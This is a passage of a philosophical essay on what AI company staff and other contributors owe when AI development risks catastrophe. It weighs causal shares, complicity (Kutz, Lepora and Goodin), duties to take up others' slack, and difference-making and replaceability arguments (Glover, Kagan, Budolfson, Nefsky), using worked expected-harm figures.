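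One could resist this conclusion by refusing to add up small risks to billions of people. Some philosophers think we should instead compare what a contributor stands to lose with the complaint each potential victim has against her. On the same assumptions, the engineer's five-thousandth share of a 10% chance is a risk of one in 50,000 to each person on Earth, and her share of a 0.1% chance is one in 5 million. Most people would let a stranger impose the smaller risk on them if his livelihood depended on it. The larger risk is more troubling, since the engineer would have to tell each of her neighbours that her job had a one-in-50,000 chance of killing him. So this reply defends small duties reasonably well if the danger is small, but less well if the danger is anywhere near what some AI researchers believe.

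Contributing to harm also seems to make a duty stricter from the start. In *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, Burri and Christie compare two mudslides. In the first, a bystander can save two villagers by running to warn them. She must do so even if it means missing a trip to the cinema, but not if it means risking her life. In the second, the mud will kill two villagers only if she crosses a certain passage straight away, because her crossing would make the slide gather momentum. Most moral philosophers think she must wait, even if a murderer is chasing her and will kill her if she does.

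Her crossing alone would kill the villagers, so we cannot learn from this case what small contributors owe. But we can change it so that the slide gathers momentum only if 5,000 people cross. It is debatable whether each of them could then permissibly cross to save her own life, and it seems much less plausible that each could do so to keep her salary.

### When other contributors do nothing

Suppose the 5,000 contributors could counteract the danger by paying $100 million for safety measures, or $20,000 each if split equally. But only 1,000 are willing to pay, which leaves $80 million of slack, the part of a shared duty left undone because some people do not do their share. Have the 1,000 done enough once they have each paid $20,000, or must they each pay up to $100,000?

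This question does not arise for every duty. Aaron Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, observes that a citizen who stays home on election day does not leave his vote for someone else to cast, since nobody should vote twice. Similarly, if an engineer stays when she ought to resign, no colleague can resign on her behalf. A contributor who must stop contributing therefore has no slack to take up, and she cannot claim to have done her part after stopping for a few weeks. Slack is a problem for remedial duties such as paying for safety work, because one person's money can replace another's.

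In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy defends the best-known limit on such duties. He argues that when some people fail to do their part, it is unfair to demand more of those who do theirs, and that we avoid this unfairness by treating the duty to help others as collective. On his view, everyone who can help owes a fair share of what the group owes, and that share never rises above what it would be if everyone complied. The 1,000 have therefore done enough at $20,000.

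Contributors to AI risk should be wary of relying on Murphy. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that his limit covers duties of beneficence, which people have because they are in a position to help. He treats the duty not to harm as one that each person has separately. An outsider who gives $20,000 to safety research can appeal to Murphy's limit when a fundraiser asks for more. A researcher's remedial duty comes from her part in creating the danger, so before appealing to the limit she would have to show that this duty is shared in the way beneficence is. The principle Jubb discusses might help her, since it describes a duty that contributors share. It might also count against her, because if 4,000 people pay nothing, the contributors have not covered the costs between them.

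The political theorist David Miller defends the same limit on other grounds in *Taking up the slack?* (2013), which discusses rescues, world poverty and countries that agree to limit their fishing, among other cases. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, he argues that shirkers, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way to a rescue, are moral agents who remain responsible for what they fail to do, so it would be wrong to pass the extra burden on to those who comply. He accepts that people who have done their share may still have humanitarian obligations to help, but not duties of justice.

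Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we do not usually refuse to help victims just because a wrongdoer is responsible for their plight. They imagine ten people with rabies. Someone deliberately used a sick dog to infect five of them, and the other five came across an infected dog by chance. All ten deserve an equal chance of treatment. People endangered by AI could likewise say that their claim to protection does not weaken when some of those who should protect them refuse.

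Zofia Stemplowska also objects to how Murphy fixes the shares. Suppose ten children are drowning and ten adults each have a duty to save one, but five of the adults walk away. Even if the duty is collective, she argues, we can divide it again among the adults who remain, so that each must now save two. Murphy has to fix the shares at some moment, but the adults may have arrived at the pond one by one, and any choice of moment seems arbitrary. The choice would be just as arbitrary for AI companies, whose staff constantly changes. Fixed shares also seem to imply that if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine must each still save a child, though none are left. If we say that their duties have lapsed, we accept that what a person owes depends partly on what others have done.

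It is not entirely clear how far Murphy would apply his principle. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say he allows that it may not cover some special emergencies, though it would if emergencies kept recurring, while Finley reads him as applying it even to drowning children. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, argues that people who refuse to do more than their fair share would often show a callous disregard for those in dire need. A comment on the blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (Richard, 2008) suggests that the limit makes more sense for legal duties than for moral ones. The law cannot account for everyone's circumstances, so it may reasonably fix a fair share and demand no more. A levy of $20,000 on everyone in the industry could be good law even if some who paid it ought to give more.

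Anja Karnein agrees that taking up slack is unfair and that the shirkers remain responsible, but argues that there can be a duty to do it anyway, because what people owe to those in need is separate from their claims against others who share the duty. The 1,000 who pay have a grievance against the 4,000, but leaving other people in danger would not settle it. Finley is inclined to agree, and thinks the unfairness might instead affect what the shirkers owe to those who took up their slack. Keith Horton takes a middle position, that the unfairness counts against the duty and counts for more as the slack grows, so the 1,000 would have a weaker objection to paying $25,000 than to paying $100,000.

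Finley examines an excuse available to shirkers in a large group. Six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers can easily save two but cannot save more than three. One swimmer saves three while the others do nothing. Each idle swimmer can say that his help would not have spared her the third rescue, because with only two people swimming, each would have had to save three. Finley thinks the swimmer who saved three can complain about both of the others, because each ignored good reasons to help and their two failures together created her extra burden. So a researcher who pays nothing cannot excuse herself by saying that her $20,000 would hardly have reduced what anyone else had to pay.

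L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a duty to make up for what others fail to do would encourage shirking, since people could rely on more conscientious colleagues. Finley answers that the shirkers would still be acting wrongly, but admits that he has no reply if Cohen's point is about how people would actually behave. The worry seems realistic at an AI company, where the staff most frightened of the technology might end up bearing their colleagues' share of the burden.

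If nobody is required to bear an unreasonable cost, the duty to take up slack has a limit too. Suppose that limit is again $500,000, and that only 100 contributors are willing to pay. An equal split of the $100 million would be $1 million each, so they owe $500,000 each and half of the bill remains unpaid. Each still owes 25 times her original share, though she has contributed no more to the danger. Even if causal shares determine how a group should divide its bill at the start, they do not determine how much each member will finally have to pay.

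### Contributors and bystanders

People who contributed nothing to the danger could pay the unpaid $50 million. Whether they should have to depends on how much more contributors must bear than bystanders. In *Dividing Harm*, Gerhard Øverland (2011) holds, as Tadros does, that even an innocent person who causes a threat must bear more than a bystander to protect her potential victim. He adds that others may use more force against her. His rule, the asymmetrical fair share procedure, requires her to take a fair share of the harm if it can be divided, and a fair share of the risk of suffering it if it can't.

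For example, suppose a cyclist's brakes fail through no fault of her own, and she is about to hit a pedestrian and break both his wrists. If she can swerve so that each of them breaks one wrist, she should. If one of them is bound to break a leg and splitting the risk equally is fair, she should accept a 50% chance of being the one who does. A passer-by who could throw himself between them has no such duty.

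The procedure needs some adjustment for 5,000 contributors and 8 billion potential victims, because dividing the costs equally among all of them would leave the victims with almost the entire bill. It makes more sense to divide the costs between the two groups first. If the contributors as a group paid half of the $100 million, each would owe $10,000 and each potential victim would owe less than a cent. But an equal split seems right only when both groups are innocent. Contributors who know of the danger have a much weaker claim to have the people they endanger share the costs, at least while they can afford to pay the full amount themselves.

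The contributors who shirked their duty should probably pay before anyone else. Contrary to the usual view, Burri and Christie argue that a person who culpably fails in even an undemanding duty to help can become liable to bear heavy burdens, for the reason Tadros suggests in the pond case. Suppose the 1,000 pay their $20,000 each, the other 4,000 pay nothing, and the delay doubles the total cost to $200 million. A government that could collect the missing $180 million would have good reason to take it all from the 4,000, at $45,000 each.

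On Øverland's view, a contributor has to bear more of the risk than a farmer who has never used a computer. The fact that a catastrophe would kill her does not mean she already bears her fair share, because it would kill the farmer too, and her risk is no greater than his.

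## The view that taking part is what matters, whatever its effect

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) holds that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for that wrong, even if her part changes nothing. He therefore rejects the idea that a contributor answers only for her own fraction of the threat, which people assume when they measure her duties by her causal share. On his view, an engineer would have to answer for the whole risk that her company imposes, rather than for a five-thousandth of it.

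### The raid on Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. Peter Levine, who heard Kutz present the case, writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that about 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crew flew to the city and that the raid did nothing to bring victory closer. He adds that just as many people would have died if only 999 planes had flown. So each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome. If people are responsible only for the differences they make, or only for events they control, then none of the 8,000 is responsible for the deaths.

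Kutz replaces both these principles with the Complicity Principle, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018) quotes in full. Under this principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for what she and the others do together, "independently of the actual difference" she makes.

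Kutz thinks an airman is connected to the fire by his intention to do his part in what the group is doing. He gives the example of two friends, one who buys wine and one who buys cheese, each because they are going to have a picnic together. Although neither friend made the picnic happen alone, both can say "We did it". An airman can say the same about Dresden, and Kutz thinks this is enough to make him accountable. Levine would not accuse any one airman of homicide, but he thinks there would be something morally wrong with an airman who did not care what had happened because he had no effect on the number of dead.

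Kutz's view still gives effects some weight. Levine points out, against a critic, that on this view a person who directly causes harm owes a special kind of accountability for it, and that complicity adds a further layer of accountability. A researcher whose idea made a dangerous model possible may therefore owe more than her colleagues do, but they are still accountable for taking part, even if their own ideas had no effect.

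*Causeless complicity* (Kutz 2007) extends the argument to accomplices in crime. After September 2001, lawyers in the US government wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture did not protect certain prisoners. Kutz thinks that interrogators would probably have committed many of the abuses without the lawyers' approval, and that some of the memoranda may have come after the interrogations they excused. He still regards the lawyers as complicit. Likewise, someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools can be an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them.

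Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, denies that anyone can take part in a wrong without making a difference to it. Kutz partly concedes this, accepting that an accomplice must do something that could have made a difference, such as giving a burglar spare tools he might have needed.

The Dresden bombing supports Kutz less than it first appears to. Each crew's bombs burned along with all the others, so on Beebee and Kaiserman's theory each crew is among the causes of the fire, even though the city would have burned without that crew. A defender of causal shares can therefore also hold the airman accountable for a small share. To separate taking part from causing, Kutz needs an example of someone who takes part but causes none of the harm.

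### Riflemen with blanks

Lars Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, describes six riflemen who are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only two of the rifles have real bullets. The prisoner knows which, but the riflemen don't. He has a hidden gun, and if he harms any one of the six, the others will panic and he can escape. If only those who cause a threat can be liable, the four men without bullets are bystanders. The prisoner must then kill a man with a bullet even if he could escape by wounding a man without one. If he can hit only the men without bullets, he must let the squad shoot him. Christie finds this hard to accept, because all six men act the same way.

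McMahan and Michael Otsuka answer that people who knowingly put others at risk are gambling. On this account, the two unlucky riflemen are like investors who lose money on the stock market, and they cannot complain that others who took the same risk lost nothing. Christie objects that an investor knows what counts as losing, whereas the riflemen know only that they might kill someone. Whether a man should lose his rights because he has a bullet is the point in dispute. One could just as well say that each rifleman gambled that he would not become the prisoner's only available target.

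Christie also disputes Tadros's view that Dan should choose Veronica over Wilma, whose letter to the hit man got lost. Tadros relies on the difference between killing and letting die. But Wilma also tried to have Dan killed, and Christie thinks this second wrong might make up for the difference. He claims only that Tadros has not shown that the two women differ in liability.

In another of Christie's cases, a senior officer watches a junior officer prepare to execute a prisoner. She could stop the execution with an order but culpably stays silent. If the prisoner can escape only by shooting her, it seems permissible for him to do so. Now suppose a still higher officer would have reversed any order she gave. Her silence then makes no difference to the outcome, yet she hardly seems less liable. The head of a safety team who expects the chief executive to overrule her is in a similar position,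 and on Christie's view her prediction would do little to excuse her silence. A junior engineer has a better excuse because she has no authority to stop anything.

Christie reaches his conclusion without relying on Kutz's theory of group action, which gives Kutz some independent support. But Wilma and the silent officer joined no group. Like the riflemen, they are to blame, so the cases may show only that blame matters. Christie suggests that group members who are equally culpable and have equal roles may be equally liable, but he leaves this for later work. He also admits that without a causal requirement it is harder to say where liability stops. The cases also don't justify attacking an AI company's staff, since that would still avert no harm.

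### Duties that do not shrink

If the wrong lies in taking part in the project, the obvious duty is to withdraw from it. A participant may also have to disavow it. Kutz says that when people act together, each person's will is represented in what the others do, so an engineer who leaves quietly and lets everyone assume she still approves has not entirely withdrawn her will from the project.

The engineer must also answer to the people she helped to put at risk. Levine thinks that the airmen owed regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An engineer's equivalent might be to tell people outside the company what it is building and how dangerous she thinks it is. Michael Davis likewise grounds a duty to blow the whistle in complicity. If the project wrongly imposes a risk, that wrong is already under way, even though the catastrophe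 has not happened and may never happen.

Suppose the project grows from 50 equal contributors to 5,000. Each one's causal share falls from 2% to 0.02%, but an engineer who was there from the start is still doing her part in the same project. She would still have to resign to withdraw, and she still owes her neighbours just as full an explanation. Similarly, if ten guests ruin a wedding, the couple will expect a full apology from each.

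Compensation is different, because contributors can divide the bill even if each is accountable for the whole wrong. A duty that never shrinks may also still be light. An apology takes little effort, and Kutz's principle does not determine how much salary an engineer must give up to withdraw.

### How complicity comes in degrees

Kutz treats intentional participation as the threshold for accountability. He thinks moral philosophers have too often stopped there, and that what a participant owes also depends on her relation to the victims and to onlookers. Lepora and Goodin (2013) measure complicity in more detail. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, they say that the blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing to it, how much she contributed or might have contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

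*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* divides each factor into parts. An accomplice is more responsible if she acts voluntarily, knows she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. The size of her contribution depends on how central and how close it was to the wrong, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she helped with the planning, among other things. She can be to blame even if she does not share the wrongdoer's purpose at all.

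Lepora and Goodin also require less for complicity than Kutz does. For them a voluntary and knowing contribution is enough, even if the contributor isn't acting together with anyone. A chip supplier who knows what its customer is building could therefore be complicit even if it regards the customer as just another buyer. Criminal law is similarly divided. According to Kutz, an accomplice in the United Kingdom need only know that she is helping with a crime, while most American courts require that she intend to help.

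Lepora and Goodin define a person's centrality to a wrong as the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the person's act is essential. If a dangerous model could come about in three ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a researcher's method is essential only to the third, her centrality is 0.2. If the company could always have hired its staff without a certain recruiter, the recruiter's centrality is zero.

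Unlike causal shares, centrality figures need not add up to one. If losing any one of its 50 members would make a project fail, each member has a centrality of one. In practice, few people in a company of 5,000 are essential to anything, so centrality tends to fall as a group grows, and some of the blame falls with it. Lepora and Goodin's view still depends partly on effects, since centrality measures what might have depended on a person. But having more colleagues does not reduce how much an engineer knows about the danger or how freely she chooses to stay.

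### Who takes part

The capabilities researcher clearly takes part, because she and her colleagues mean to build a more powerful model together. None of them wants a catastrophe, but Kutz does not require participants to approve of the harm. Pauer-Studer describes Kutz's example of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he has doubts about what it is doing.

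The safety researcher is more like Miriam, another of Kutz's characters. Miriam has pacifist leanings, but the US Defense Department funds her research in a university lab on a technology with likely military uses. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that we cannot make sense of her work there without mentioning the department's goal. A safety researcher whose job is to make the next model fit to sell could say she only works on safety, and Kutz could give her the same reply. Someone who studies how to detect deception in models and publishes the results for anyone to use has a better defence, because she could do the same job at a university with no model to sell.

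Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they can easily keep their work and its purpose apart in their minds. She would ask instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims that make up the organisation. A basketball player may sometimes break the rules, but he cannot reject them all and remain a basketball player. Similarly, if a safety researcher says that her job is to stop dangerous models, but her managers may release any model over her objection, she is describing a job that does not exist at her company. On this test, whether safety staff are complicit depends partly on what powers they have.

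The cook's work makes sense without AI, since he would make the same lunches at a bank. By the test Kutz applies to Miriam, he does not take part, even if he knows exactly what the diners do. The land-mine engineer is a problem for this conclusion, because Kutz calls him complicit for his constant dealings with the company, which the cook also has. The cook is easier to classify on Lepora and Goodin's account. He may be complicit because he knowingly contributes something, but he could hardly be much to blame, since his contribution is neither close nor central.

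A subscriber pays for help with her emails and is not trying to do her part in anything. Levine raises the similar case of the Washington Beltway, where everyone drives too fast and at least one person dies each day, though no average driver makes the road any more dangerous. The drivers have no common project, so it is unclear whether any of them is complicit. But Levine thinks someone who chooses to buy stock in a company whose negligence kills people has a moral problem, even if she had no reason to know about the negligence. He leaves open the case of a reporter who travels with a military unit that kills a civilian. An outside evaluator who works from an AI company's offices would raise the same doubt.

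### Miller, Elmore and their critics

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who opposes the AI industry, argues in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* that progress towards AGI, or artificial general intelligence, could slow greatly if AI research became morally taboo. In later forum comments he urged people to call those who build such systems evil and to shun them, including most safety staff, whose work he considers little more than public relations. He ruled out violence, and he wanted people who quit and tell the public what they saw to be accepted again. He reasoned that laws and treaties will come too late, and that critics who cannot affect the staff's salaries can still lower their status.

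A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that most people at AI companies are of ordinary character or better, and do not think their work is as harmful as Miller thinks it is. The researcher thought that working there reduced the danger on balance, but put the chance that this was a terrible mistake at around 25%. Sincere disbelief counts in a person's favour on Lepora and Goodin's account, because they ask what an accomplice knew. But someone who sees a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm can hardly claim ignorance. Another commenter would call the work evil but not the workers, since people tend to stop listening once they are called evil. A third accepted stigma for those responsible for building the most powerful systems, but not for everyone associated with AI.

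Miller's case for stigma depends largely on what stigma would achieve. One could agree that every employee is complicit and still think that shunning them would only drive them closer together.

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, tells AI company staff to quit and says that each is "probably just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". She thinks that when people join a company to influence it, it ends up influencing them, and that they stop warning the public because of secrecy agreements, friendships or hopes of a job. When a commenter asked what would happen if safety-minded staff all left, she answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but that the movement outside them would become clearer and more effective. So in her view staff should leave even if their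 company carries on as before.

Elmore counts many kinds of involvement as taking part. She calls even small investments in AI companies hazardous, because they tie the investor's success to the company's. She also says the average effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, is complicit in making OpenAI and Anthropic look safer than they are. When Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher at a grantmaking organisation, announced that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore publicly accused him of selling out.

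Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore's post that the advice was at best overstated and probably harmful. He was glad for people to consider whether they were henchmen, but denied that this was the deep truth of their situation. He also thought that people who want jobs in AI policy have stronger reasons to keep quiet than people at the companies, and that time at a company can give someone a better platform. Others defended joining to do safety research or gain influence. Another commenter asked why the companies pay so much if, as Elmore says, these people are not really helping. Will Aldred answered that she meant they were not making the companies safer, though they might still be making them richer.

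Jason was undecided about whether people should work at the companies, but he suggested precautions for those who do. They could live well below their salaries, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. On Kutz's view, the last precaution might matter most, because someone who has publicly said when she will quit has limited what she is willing to be part of.

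### Is almost everyone complicit?

If small investors and the average effective altruist are complicit, nearly everyone seems to be. Many people with a pension own a small part of some AI company without having chosen to. Such a broad charge is easy to ignore, and a researcher can't use it to judge whether her job is worse than anyone else's.

Kutz can avoid some of this by requiring intention, since the pension saver is not trying to do her part in building AI. Lepora and Goodin can accept that she is complicit once she knows where her money goes, but only very slightly. They also hold that complicity, though wrong in itself, may be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve some greater good. For example, an aid worker might have to bargain with a militia to reach the wounded. Similarly, a safety researcher could be complicit in the AI project and still be right to stay.

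This reply works well for the pension saver, because almost any decent reason outweighs a very slight wrong. It works less well for AI staff, because an accomplice's blame depends partly on how bad the main wrong is, and few wrongs could be worse than recklessly risking human extinction. A high salary is not the sort of greater good Lepora and Goodin have in mind. It also doesn't help an engineer to point out that someone else would do her job, since on Kutz's view her fault never lay in making things worse. The safety researcher can claim a greater good, but only if she achieves something that would not have happened without her. So even if we ignore effects in deciding whether she is complicit, she has to appeal to them to justify staying.

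## The view that only the difference one makes matters

If a safety researcher can justify staying only by pointing to what would not have happened without her, perhaps everyone else at the company should be judged the same way. On this view, contributing to AI development is wrong only because of the harm it adds, so nobody has a duty to stop unless stopping would make a difference. The difference a person makes is how much the risk would change if she acted otherwise, given how everyone else would respond.

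In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) illustrates the idea with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream. A girl in a village downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if the owner had disposed of the waste safely. For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, he acted wrongly for that reason.

The view is most attractive when we consider that the people at risk want the risk to fall. Suppose an engineer gives up $900,000 to leave her job, and the company fills it the next week with someone just as good. Her neighbours are as likely to die as before. It seems odd to demand such a sacrifice when nobody gains from it.

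Kagan thinks we can't tell from a person's share of a group's results whether her own act has any effect. Suppose five people can together save 25 lives, though four would be enough. If each gets credit for an equal share, each saves five. Now suppose one of the five could instead go elsewhere and save someone who will otherwise die. If we count shares, she should stay with the group, because five lives are more than one. But her leaving would raise the number saved from 25 to 26. Derek Parfit (1984) also rejects the "share-of-the-total" view in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, and says we should look at what each act changes.

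### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a contract killer or police torturer could give the same excuse, and most of us would not take it seriously. Still, he thinks anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences will find the argument very hard to answer.

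A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Following David Lyons, Glover answers that the result depends on how we describe what everyone does. If all biologists worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But if biologists took such jobs only when someone equally qualified would otherwise have taken them, there would be no more weapons research than before.

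Glover finds side effects more promising. If the scientist refuses the job, he might do useful research instead, while the other applicants probably care less about whether their work is useful. Refusing might also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked as slowly as he could, the habit of deceit might spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admits that side effects may not always be decisive. They count for much less if nobody listens to the scientist, he has a large family to support, and he has little hope of finding other work.

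Many people would say that even this scientist should refuse, so that he at least is not the one who does it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a brave man takes no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. It resembles Kutz's view that taking part is what matters. Glover objects that when refusing leads to worse results, the person who refuses puts his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He suspects that we accept the principle partly because we admire people who live by it, and that we confuse an admirable character with a right decision. He adds that Solzhenitsyn's own defiance probably did a lot of good, so a consequentialist can approve of it too.

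Advisers who help people choose careers that do good later took up the argument from replaceability. On this argument, someone who takes a job adds only the difference between her work and the work of the person the company would otherwise have hired. Some of these advisers now distrust the argument, partly because companies try to hire the best applicant, so the person who gets the offer will probably do more than the runner-up would have. If the work is harmful, that is a reason to turn the job down. A company that pays very high salaries is also presumably short of good people, which would make anyone it hires harder to replace.

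### A tiny chance of a vast harm

In making this excuse, the engineer may also be treating a very small difference as no difference. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, accepts that it may make no sense to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally killing one person. But he thinks it is not irrational for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death.

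Kagan applies this reasoning to collective harms. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25th sale. A customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a one-in-25 chance of causing farmers to raise and kill 25 more birds, so her purchase causes one expected death. More generally, if one of *n* people's actions will trigger a harm of size *H*, and each person is equally likely to be the one who triggers it, each person's expected harm is *H*/*n*.

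If all an engineer knows is that one of 5,000 contributors will tip the world into catastrophe, the expected difference she makes is one 5,000th of the harm, which is also her causal share if we divide the harm equally. The expected difference and the causal share differ when she knows more than that, as she nearly always does. She knows, for instance, that the company will advertise her job if she leaves.

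Suppose one worker's contribution adds one in a billion to the risk that 8 billion people die. That is 8 expected deaths. If her replacement would do nine-tenths of the same work, her leaving prevents 0.8 expected deaths. If leaving costs her $900,000, she gives up about $1.1 million for each expected death she prevents. If nobody replaced her, the figure would be about $110,000.

One in a billion is an invented figure, but a single engineer could affect the risk even if her work doesn't decide whether a catastrophe happens. Glover gives the example of someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage and makes everyone's power cut a hundredth of a second longer. An engineer might similarly make a dangerous model arrive slightly sooner. If 5,000 people together make it arrive two years sooner, the average is about three and a half hours each. If every extra year to prepare would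 lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, losing three and a half hours would raise it by about four in a million, which is 32,000 expected deaths. Nobody knows the true figures, but one in a billion is not obviously too high.

### Who would replace her, and with what result

How much an engineer achieves by leaving depends first on the supply of labour. If many qualified people want her job at the current salary, the company quickly refills it. If few people can do it, the company must leave some of the work undone or hire someone from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill. Her effect is the reduction in work across the whole industry, so she can't measure it by looking only at whether her own company replaces her.

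Workers with rare skills make a larger difference, both because they contribute more and because a replacement would make up less of their contribution. Suppose a researcher's ideas raise the risk by ten in a billion, or 80 expected deaths, and the best available replacement would raise it by half as much. If she leaves, she prevents 40 expected deaths, fifty times the engineer's 0.8.

She may not know whether her work raises the risk or lowers it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it raises the risk by one in a billion, and a 40% chance that it lowers the risk by the same amount, perhaps because her company is more careful than its rivals. The expected harm then falls from 8 deaths to 1.6. If a replacement would do nine-tenths of the work, leaving prevents only 0.16 expected deaths, and at even odds it prevents none. If her replacement would do the same work but ignore the faults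 that she would have reported, leaving could make things worse. A view that makes duties depend so heavily on guesses is easy to abuse, especially for someone with $900,000 at stake.

Her next job matters too. If she moves into safety work that lowers the risk by one in two billion, she saves 4 lives in expectation, five times as many as she saves by leaving. Glover's scientist had a similar reason to look for useful research.

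Her example could also lead others to resign. Glover uses the word "spiral" for cases in which each act makes more acts of the same type likely, as when votes for a small party persuade other people that it can win. Suppose each resignation leads, on average, to half of another. One engineer's resignation then produces two in all (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), which prevent 1.6 expected deaths if the others' resignations have the same effect as hers. If each resignation leads to nine-tenths of another, the total is ten resignations and 8 expected deaths prevented. But Glover warns that we can rarely tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

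### When the system absorbs one person's effect

Kagan's calculation gives each of the butcher's customers an expected effect equal to the average effect. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross make much the same argument. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2018) shows that the expected and average effects can be very different. He imagines a man, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest cheaply. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, which is 5,000 more than usual. But a customer who knows Richard's sales figures knows that her purchase is extremely unlikely to be the 18,001st. Her chance of triggering the extra printing is far below one in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying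 a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain many such buffers. Even small ones can absorb one person's effect if they are reliable. The distance to the nearest tipping point matters most, and people often have some evidence about it. Beebee and Kaiserman make a similar point about a munitions factory that employs 100 people and would run just as well with 99.

An AI company has buffers too. Suppose it cannot start training its next model until a shipment of chips arrives in June, but its software will be ready in April. If one engineer leaves and her leaving makes the software two days late, training still starts in June. If the chips and the software were due in the same week, her departure might delay the model.

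*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that a buffer may make a group's action ineffective as well as an individual's. Suppose it would take more than 30 resignations to use up the two spare months, and only ten engineers are willing to go. Then all ten resigning together would be as pointless as one resigning alone. If 40 are willing, they can delay the model, so each has a good reason to find out who the others are before deciding that her own resignation would be useless.

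The stakes also make buffers less reassuring for AI staff than for people who buy chickens. If buffers reduce an expected effect to a ten-thousandth of the average, the engineer whose equal share of the danger is 160,000 expected deaths still has an expected effect of 16 deaths. Budolfson would answer that the chance of making a difference can become nearly infinitesimal, as it does for a single voter when one candidate has a secure lead. That seems right for a subscriber, whose monthly fee is very unlikely to change how many chips a company orders. The answer applies less clearly to research staff, many of whom do work that the company is in a hurry to finish.

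### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to consider only the difference one makes. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses an example from Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. One extra pint gives each man about a drop, which seems too little for him to notice. If that means nobody has a reason to add a pint, the men may get nothing. *What Is the Point of Helping?* describes the general problem that when people would jointly do wrong by acting in some way, but have no reason to avoid it, each will presumably act that way.

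Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, proposes that an act can help even if it makes no difference by itself. She does not think every causal contribution helps, because some are superfluous. If the cart already holds all the water the men could drink, another pint would not help them. But as long as they might still go thirsty for lack of water, a pint can be part of what relieves them.

An engineer's resignation could help in the same way. Suppose a company will slow down if enough people leave, and might carry on only because too few do. Her leaving could then be part of what slows it down, even if no release date depends on her. But if the company immediately replaces her with someone just as good, it has lost nothing, and it is hard to see how her leaving has helped, apart from its effect on other people. Nefsky's account therefore seems to be a better reply to the worry about buffers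 than to the case of Glover's scientist.

Nefsky also argues that appeals to participation, such as Kutz's, cannot replace an account of how an act helps. Suppose someone asks why she should give up her pint of water if it won't do any good. Telling her that she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst doesn't answer her, because she doubts that a useless pint plays any part in that. She could also express solidarity by keeping her water and holding up a sympathetic banner, so solidarity doesn't explain why she should add the pint. Likewise, if the only point of resigning were to express concern about AI, an engineer could keep her job and wear a badge. Nefsky accepts that participation and fairness may give people further reasons, but only once we know how their acts could help.

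The account is less useful for working out how much a person must give up. An engineer who knows that leaving would prevent 0.8 expected deaths can compare that with the $900,000 she would lose. If she knows only that leaving could help, she has a reason to leave but no obvious way to tell whether it outweighs the money.

### Leverage instead of share

A person's causal share can be large even when the difference she makes is small. The researcher whose training method a rival team was about to publish anyway has a causal share of one half on Beebee and Kaiserman's measure. But the difference she makes is close to nothing, because the rivals' method would have been available almost as soon.

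Someone with a small share of the responsibility can also make a large difference. If a project needs all 50 of its members, each has an equal share of 2%, but any one of them could end the danger by leaving. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate with three judges, two of whom vote for the winner. He would have lost if either of those judges had voted the other way, or if he had not spoken well, so he and the two judges each made the whole difference to his victory. Shares must add up to 100%, but the differences people make can add up to far more, or to almost nothing when everyone is replaceable.

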